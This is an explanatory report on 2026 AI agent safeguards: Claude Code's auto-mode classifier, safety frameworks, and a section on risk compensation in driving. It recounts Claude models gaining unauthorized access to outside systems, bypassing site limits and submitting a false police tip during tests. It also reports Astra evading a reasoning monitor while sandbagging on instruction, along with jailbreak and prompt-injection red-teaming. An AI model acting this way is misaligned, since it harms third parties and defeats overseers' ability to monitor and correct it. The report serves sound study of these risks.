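In March 2026 Anthropic introduced the classifier as part of auto mode. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the mode as a middle path between approving each action by hand and using a setting that skips all checks. Autonomy was an explicit aim, since Anthropic complained in the announcement that frequent prompts kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

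Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system handles three kinds of action:

1. Reading and searching go ahead without a check because they can't change anything. So do actions covered by narrow rules that the user has set.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers can review and undo them.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

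The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions. It does not receive Claude's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. A separate detector scans those contents and warns Claude of anything that looks like an attempt to hijack it.

Because so much is left out, the classifier lacks some useful information. If a user says "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job's name or guessed it. But when Anthropic's engineers included the omitted material, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went too far. When they left that material out and also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions than before but blocked some that users had plainly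 requested.

The classifier applies more than 20 rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organization or bypassing a review. It also checks whether the user authorized the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), and Claude started deleting branches on a remote server. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

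### Two stages

The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on actions by its staff's agents and on artificial attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
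|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces false alarms and adds misses. The overall miss rate is

misses = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

where *m* is the share of dangerous actions that the first stage misses and *r* is the share of flagged dangerous actions that the second stage releases. With *m* at 0.066 and the total at 0.17, *r* is about 0.11. The second stage thus releases about 11% of the dangerous actions it reviews, compared with about 95% of the harmless ones. More than half of the misses come from this second look.

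Anthropic accepted a 17% miss rate to make the system usable. A check that wrongly stopped one action in twelve would annoy people, and some would switch it off, leaving them less protected than they would be with the less strict check.

The 17% is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A request to tidy up a set of changes, for example, doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history.

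### When a person gets control back

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, it shuts down. Anthropic has since specified some actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To do one of these, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

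False alarms will rarely trigger the limit of 20, because at a rate of 0.4% it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce that many. This spares users pointless interruptions, but it also means that a person steps back in only when the classifier repeatedly flags actions or Claude stops on its own. If the classifier approves a dangerous action, nobody is asked to review it.

Claude often stops on its own to ask for clarification. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also did so more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

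### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The strongest evidence for auto mode is a study comparing its classifier with people. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited by a research vendor, to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage. The classifier judged the same commands.

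| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone. For people as inattentive as these testers, there is little reason to keep the prompt as a backup.

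Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The setting was artificial, though, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. A programmer whose customer database is at stake might read more carefully. Catching dangerous commands is also not enough, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The low false alarm rate comes from a separate test on different actions.

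Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average doesn't show whether every tester notices about one in seven or one tester in seven notices nearly all of them. In the second case, a minority of users would give up a good check by switching to automatic approval. The switch would have made little difference in this experiment, because the classifier also caught 137 of the 143 commands that testers blocked. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and the overreaching actions in Anthropic's log were probably harder to judge.

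### Real sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from actual use and found that serious unrequested harm was less than half as common in auto mode as under manual approval. A model graded the harm from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant 7 or more, for example deleting records from a database that customers depend on. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

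Users choose the mode, which may explain some of the gap. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode and checking each action by hand when his work touches live systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more chances to cause serious harm, even if manual checking works as well as auto mode. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Comparing the two modes on similar tasks would be a better test.

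Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the classifier. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen it, and Apollo tested it again with others Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because the attacks were deliberately malicious, while many of the mistakes in Anthropic's own log came from an agent going too far in helping.

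### The comparison with Codex

OpenAI's Codex has a comparable setting called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in July 2026. Trajectory Labs tried each of 72 prompt injections ten times per model. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data.

| Successful attacks | Without the automatic check | With it |
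|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |

The left-hand column shows that Claude resisted almost every attack before the classifier was involved. This matters more than the result Anthropic presents as a success for auto mode, because it left very few attacks for the classifier to stop. Codex's check made a much bigger difference, stopping about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test is therefore good evidence that these Claude models resist prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it provides very little evidence about which company has the better classifier.

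Some of the test conditions may also have affected the result. Trajectory Labs tested both products with its own browser connection, which lacked the protections that each company builds into theirs. The attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

### How much more do the agents do?

According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default. Much of that increase comes from removing the approval prompts, each of which counted as an interruption. The increase means that people are checking less often, not that Claude does nine times as much work.

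Some of the new work runs overnight and would hardly have been practical if someone had to stay up to approve each command. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three sets of code changes for review. His team uses such agents to improve the test scores of its driving software. The agent proposes a change, runs an experiment and continues from the result.

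The change is more modest for the average customer. Anthropic reports about 25% more code submissions among team and enterprise adopters, but this figure may overstate the effect of auto mode because the people who switched first may already have been the most enthusiastic users. The number of submissions also doesn't measure their quality.

Users were already granting Claude more autonomy before auto mode existed. In the February study, new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so roughly twice as often. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when Claude starts until it stops), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

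That is plausible, but interruptions don't clearly show how closely people are paying attention. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). In another 17%, they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. People may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and someone who is asleep while an agent works can't interrupt it.

The same study looked at agents that other companies build on Claude. On the simplest tasks, 87% of actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Of all actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take eight that nobody could undo. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it tended to overestimate human involvement.

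Anthropic concluded that rules requiring people to approve every action would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its later experiment with testers supports it. A better rule might require companies to show that the person or system checking actions catches the dangerous ones.

### Who gains from the new default

The best defence of automatic approval is that many users had already stopped checking. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance. Many of those rules covered programming languages such as Python, which can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules and sends the commands to the classifier.

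Anthropic's competitors and customers were also moving toward automatic approval. Before auto mode, Zhou had started building a similar system at Nuro that used a small model to approve the routine 90% of actions and send the rest to a person. Without Anthropic's classifier, programmers would probably have let agents run unattended, some with homemade checks and some with none.

But the change of default in August 2026 did less for people who had turned checks off than this defence suggests. Users who had chosen their own default kept it, though some saw a one-time offer to switch. Settings changed automatically only for users still on the original default, which was manual approval. The change can be defended for them only if the classifier checks better than they did, which is likely true of most of them, given the experiment with testers.

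Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Suppose such a reviewer catches 95 of 100 overreaching actions. At its measured miss rate, auto mode's classifier would let 17 through instead of 5. The reviewer can switch back to manual approval, and Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. But new users may never learn to read the commands.

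Programmers who approve each step also know roughly what the agent has done. A programmer who returns after six hours because the classifier has blocked three actions in a row first has to work out what happened. Bainbridge described the same difficulty for operators who had to take over a chemical plant.

The new default probably makes each action safer on average. Whether it reduces total harm also depends on how many more actions the agents take. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users already average 20 hours a week using it.

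### Anthropic takes away internet access

Increases in autonomy can be reversed. In 2026 Anthropic restricted what Claude could do in the company's tests after several incidents on other people's systems.

In the four most serious cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the real internet, so the tests lacked the confinement that was supposed to make them acceptable. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth after discovering a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

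Anthropic first responded with another classifier. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the classifier monitors for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much stricter than auto mode, which lets Claude keep trying other approaches after a block.

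In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed more incidents, from both tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data that required payment or a token, and getting around limits in Claude's own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the practical effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier cases.

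On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. A check based on what the user authorized might not have helped much, because the assignment was to perform tasks on real pages.

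Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Less than two weeks after that report, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The two decisions can be reconciled because evaluations need the live web less than customers do. An evaluation can often use a copy of a website with some loss of realism, but customers often need their agents to use the real internet, and disconnecting those agents would remove much of what customers pay for.

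## Safeguards as a condition for releasing stronger models

Safeguards are protections around a deployed AI model, such as classifiers, access limits and account checks. Anthropic used a classifier to justify letting Claude Code run without a person approving each step. In April 2026 it restricted a model because of the model's hacking ability. In June it used a larger set of safeguards to justify the general release of another model in the same class.

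### The if-then rule

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. The companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The central rule is conditional. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the company may release it only with adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

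- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems, given only a general goal.

Under this rule, a company has to keep a model from the public until its safeguards are good enough. The same rule can then justify releasing the model, because its danger is no longer a reason to withhold it, even though it is as capable as before.

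Much therefore depends on which safeguards count as good enough. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objected that the required level of assurance was very unclear. An internal group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them, so the company that wants to sell the model also judges whether it is safe to sell.

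### What the safeguards do

OpenAI and Anthropic combine several kinds of protection:

1. Refusals. Developers train the model itself to turn down harmful requests.
2. Classifiers on requests and answers. OpenAI first runs a quick check for dangerous topics, then sends anything suspicious to a slower model that reasons about it, much like the two stages of Claude Code's auto mode.
3. Routing. A weaker model answers the request instead.
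4. Account checks. Vetted users get abilities that others don't, and accounts that look risky get stricter limits.
5. Monitoring. The company looks for misuse spread over many conversations and can suspend the account.

No single layer is strong enough. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on hacking requests designed to trick it into helping, with the other layers off. The model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker sent ten such requests and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be

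1 − 0.915^10 = 59%

For GPT-5.6 Sol it would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why companies also watch accounts. An attacker who has to try many times gives the company more chances to notice.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, committed the company to pausing both development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, as GovAI explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

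Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the world could become less safe. According to Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), it had also hoped for an industry consensus on the risks that never formed. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

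This argument is reasonable if a pause by one company wouldn't slow the others and if that company makes the industry safer by staying near the front. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and then nobody pauses. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023. A pledge to stop matters most when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge as stopping became harder.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth much.

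The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes recommendations for the whole industry and provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review. These measures could make Anthropic's decisions easier to check, but a risk report does not stop a training run. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by 26 May, two weeks before it released Fable 5.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to announce the change, find that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

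### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic soon restricted access to a model without the pledge. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

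According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, models of this class can find and exploit software flaws well enough to make attacks substantially easier and cheaper. They can also carry out other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it.

Claude Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. Anthropic says it had since made its safeguards robust enough.

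The underlying model had not become less dangerous. Anthropic released the same model with the hacking safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5, to its Glasswing partners and told them to expect it to match or somewhat exceed Mythos Preview in most cases.

Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train a competitor. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they flag, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so it could detect attacks spread over many requests.

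The company offered four main pieces of evidence:

- With the classifiers blocking flagged requests, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tests. The testers did not try to evade the classifiers.
- Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to earn rewards for a "universal jailbreak", a trick that works on many forbidden requests, and found none.
- Another outside partner made single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.
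- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

The institute's result is the most worrying, because criminals have more time than its testers had and could make money if they succeeded. Anthropic itself reported all four results. It concedes that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and it wants to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. In April it had said that safeguards must "reliably prevent misuse". Whether it met that condition depends on how quickly it notices an attack.

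General release also gives more would-be attackers access to the model. If it gave access to 1,000 times as many, safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of their attacks to keep misuse at the level of a restricted release without safeguards.

Broad classifiers also flag honest users. Anthropic reports that fewer than 5% of sessions trigger them. If 1 session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifiers caught every one, along with 5% of the rest, they would flag 1,000 attacks and about 500,000 harmless sessions in every 10 million. Only about 1 flagged session in 500 would be an attack. Most people lose little when Opus 4.8 answers instead, but biologists lose more. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sped up parts of the company's drug design work about tenfold, while Fable 5 redirects most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8.

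The release also made more autonomy available, since Fable 5 can work alone for longer than any earlier Claude model. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that the model made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team over two months by hand. The release is an unusually clear example of the permission route, because the hacking classifiers contributed nothing to this ability, but Anthropic would probably not have released the model in June without them.

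### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI faced a harder decision with GPT-6 Astra, which reached Critical, the highest level of the company's framework. The 2025 version of the framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company had specified them, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

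| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organizations, with paying customers to follow within days |

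OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause only for activities that fell short of the new controls. OpenAI separately paused some training for two weeks after an accident with other models, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The accident seems to have slowed training at least as much as the threshold did.

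OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that one precaution, monitoring, used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. On 18 August, OpenAI still described revising the framework as future work, so it appears to have taken a few weeks to decide what a Critical model needed, while preparing to release one.

OpenAI had to guard against two dangers: people using Astra to attack others, and Astra acting without permission. Against the first, it relied on refusals, classifiers and limited access. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI found new ones in its own searches and then addressed them.

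Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw when it ran with ordinary access, compared with 92% under "Daybreak Blue", a setting for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that Astra's safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to hacking.

For the second danger, OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face accident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks, with tempting but off-limits security systems nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A monitor also reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it, though harm can occur before the monitor reacts.

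But Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at hiding its reasoning. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test on purpose and avoid detection. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's attempts but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that such findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors.

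That qualification is fair, but the monitor exists in case the tests of Astra's behaviour are wrong, so its weakness matters even if the results look good. *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

OpenAI also published results from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. When told to follow a constraint on its written reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though its control weakened over longer stretches. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier models could without writing out reasoning for a monitor to read. The institute had limited time and did not directly test whether Astra can evade monitors.

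OpenAI appears to have been cautious in rating Astra Critical. Its experts watched Astra build a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, then adapt it to the official release in another 12. The outside firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited the lack of such an attack as a reason to avoid the Critical rating.

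CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical, came out in November.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and removing the ability itself

The Chinese company Moonshot took a different approach in October 2026. To limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test.

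Removing material about attacks from a model's training data reduces its ability to hack, whereas a classifier only blocks the use of that ability. The effect may be limited, because a model that is good at programming can probably work out much of hacking without having read about attacks. Removing enough material to prevent that might also make the model worse at ordinary programming and at helping defenders find flaws.

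Moonshot had a good reason to change the model itself, because it publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can use them to run the models on their own computer, where they can leave out a classifier and nobody checks their account.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit on hacking | Classifiers send requests to a weaker model | Refusals, classifiers and monitoring | Less hacking material in training |
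| Who gets more hacking ability | Approved partners, through Mythos 5 | Approved users, through Daybreak | Anyone able to retrain it |
| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes | Yes | No, once people have the weights |

Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch. Moonshot couldn't cut off people who have already downloaded its model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK institute's warning that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

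Kimi K3, an earlier model, was already moderately capable of carrying out cyberattacks. On a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's best outputs. If he is right, Anthropic's distillation classifier failed to prevent it, and the general release of Fable 5 helped produce a model that lacks comparable safeguards.

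### Whether to build or how to ship

Supporters of conditional release can argue that, without safeguards, Anthropic would have had to withhold Fable 5 from the public or release it unprotected. Withholding it would have denied millions of people a useful tool, perhaps only for a short time. The Decoder reports that the UK institute had put open models four to seven months behind the leaders. A restricted release followed by a protected one gives defenders some of those months to fix their software, and most other users still get the model.

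A less favourable reading is that the frameworks shift the question from whether to build a model to how to release it. By the time a company tests a model against a threshold, it has already paid for the training and has customers waiting. It then asks whether the classifiers are strong enough, which its engineers can usually resolve with more work. It is under less pressure to ask whether anyone should build a model that can break into well-defended systems on its own. Anthropic's framework did address building through a pledge to pause, but the company removed that pledge.

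OpenAI's framework still covers development at the Critical level, and OpenAI did delay training. But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a plan to give paying customers access within days of the launch. That was less than four weeks after the company first announced the model might be Critical. By the end of September, OpenAI was also using Astra to power always-on agents called "dots".

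The favourable reading fits individual releases better. Fable 5 is almost certainly safer with classifiers than without them, and both companies have withheld models when they judged the protections too weak. The critical reading better describes 2026 as a whole, when each restriction lasted weeks or months and a model at least as capable followed.

Both companies were competing to build these models anyway, so safeguards probably weren't the cause. Safeguards more likely allowed general release some months earlier, so the companies sooner earned revenue that helps pay for the next model. Companies also had reasons to be careful besides their frameworks. For example, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to.

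A clearer test would come if a company found that it couldn't make a model safe enough and stopped building stronger ones until it could. The closest case was GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI released the model's successor by November.

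## Risk compensation: when a safety gain is spent on more use

Anthropic's safeguards made each use of its strongest models safer, and they also let the company offer those models to far more people. Economists have studied a similar pattern among drivers since the 1970s. They ask how much of a safety gain people give back by taking more risks:

offset = 1 − (actual fall in harm ÷ fall expected if nobody changed their behaviour)

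If engineers expect a device to cut deaths by 20% and deaths fall by 15%, the offset is 25%. An offset of 100% means deaths did not change, and anything higher means they rose.

### Peltzman and the first car-safety rules

In 1966 the United States introduced its first safety rules for new cars, which required seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other equipment. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without these devices. In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that the rules had not reduced deaths.

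Peltzman reasoned that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to slow down, and they want to arrive sooner. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes how he tested this with US data from 1947 to 1972. He estimated how death rates before the safety rules had depended on factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers, then projected those rates forward. Actual deaths were no lower than the projection. Pedestrian deaths and crashes that only damaged property had increased, as one would expect if drivers were better protected but less careful.

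The weak point is the projection of how many people would have died without the rules. If the projection is 100 and 80 people died with the rules, the estimate is that the rules saved 20 lives, but if the projection is 80, the estimated benefit is zero.

Later researchers got different answers. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to studies in which seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and allowed for more factors, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some offset, but far too little to cancel the benefit. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model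 with richer data and found little or no offset.

Peltzman has since called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate to redo it. But he also points out in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that his critics accept the basic theory and disagree only about the size of the effect.

Studies of seat-belt laws suggest that some of the risk may move to other people. After Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, but deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. The researchers were cautious about the cause because other things had changed too. In Newfoundland, belt use rose from 16% to 77% after a new law, but drivers there did not become more aggressive than drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law, and they slowed down on expressways.

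In an influential study, *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that changes in driving completely offset the safety gain from airbags and anti-lock brakes. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, during which 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Careful drivers were more likely to buy these features, so a simple comparison would have overstated the features' benefit. After allowing for this, the researchers found no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers were trading the added safety for speed.

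That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The sample included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse and another 16 with a possible injury, so the study could easily have missed a worthwhile reduction in injuries. It also did not measure how fast anyone drove.

Two of the same researchers, Maheshri and Winston (2026), now criticize the whole field in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. They argue that researchers can't measure how well a safety device works from police accident reports, because the reports leave out drivers who avoided a crash. Simulators and test tracks have a different problem, since a driver who can't get hurt has little reason to be careful. These problems are a good argument for experiments on real roads, which are rare.

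### Munich's taxis

The best-known experiment of this kind took place in Munich in the 1980s. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without anti-lock brakes. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

According to Vrolix, the drivers of taxis with anti-lock brakes began to drive faster, turn more sharply, keep to their lanes less accurately and get into more situations where somebody had to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. When the researchers analysed a further year of accidents, they found no overall difference between taxis with and without the brakes, but those with them had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should help most.

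Taxi drivers in Oslo behaved similarly. Those with anti-lock brakes stayed an average of 2.2 seconds behind the car ahead, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 km/h. Unlike in Munich, though, drivers who already liked to follow closely may have been more likely to have anti-lock brakes, so the brakes may not explain the whole difference.

The Munich taxi drivers seem to have offset about 100% of the safety gain from anti-lock brakes, which fits NHTSA's finding that the brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. But taxi drivers are unusual because they spend all day in the car, learn quickly what the brakes can do, and can earn more by arriving sooner.

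The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde thought such results reflected a general law. In his theory of risk homeostasis, each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour until they reach it, much as a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature. If so, a safety device would do no lasting good unless it also changed the target. This is hard to reconcile with stability control, which NHTSA estimates prevented over a third of the relevant deaths in cars.

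Vrolix takes a more useful approach from the researcher James Hedlund, asking four questions about each device: whether people notice it, whether it affects them, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and whether they are free to do so. Taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes would answer yes to all four. Stability control gets fewer yes answers because most drivers never feel it working.

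### Racing drivers

Racing data avoids some of the problems with ordinary road data. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), the economist Russell Sobel explains that NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, let him compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer.

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that drivers took more risks in safer cars. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), they used races from 1972 to 1993 and estimated that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. If injuries rise in proportion to reckless driving, the net effect is

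0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918

Injuries fall by about 8% instead of 10%, so roughly one fifth of the reduction is lost. The same pattern held for five drivers with long careers, so it probably isn't explained by newcomers who drive differently.

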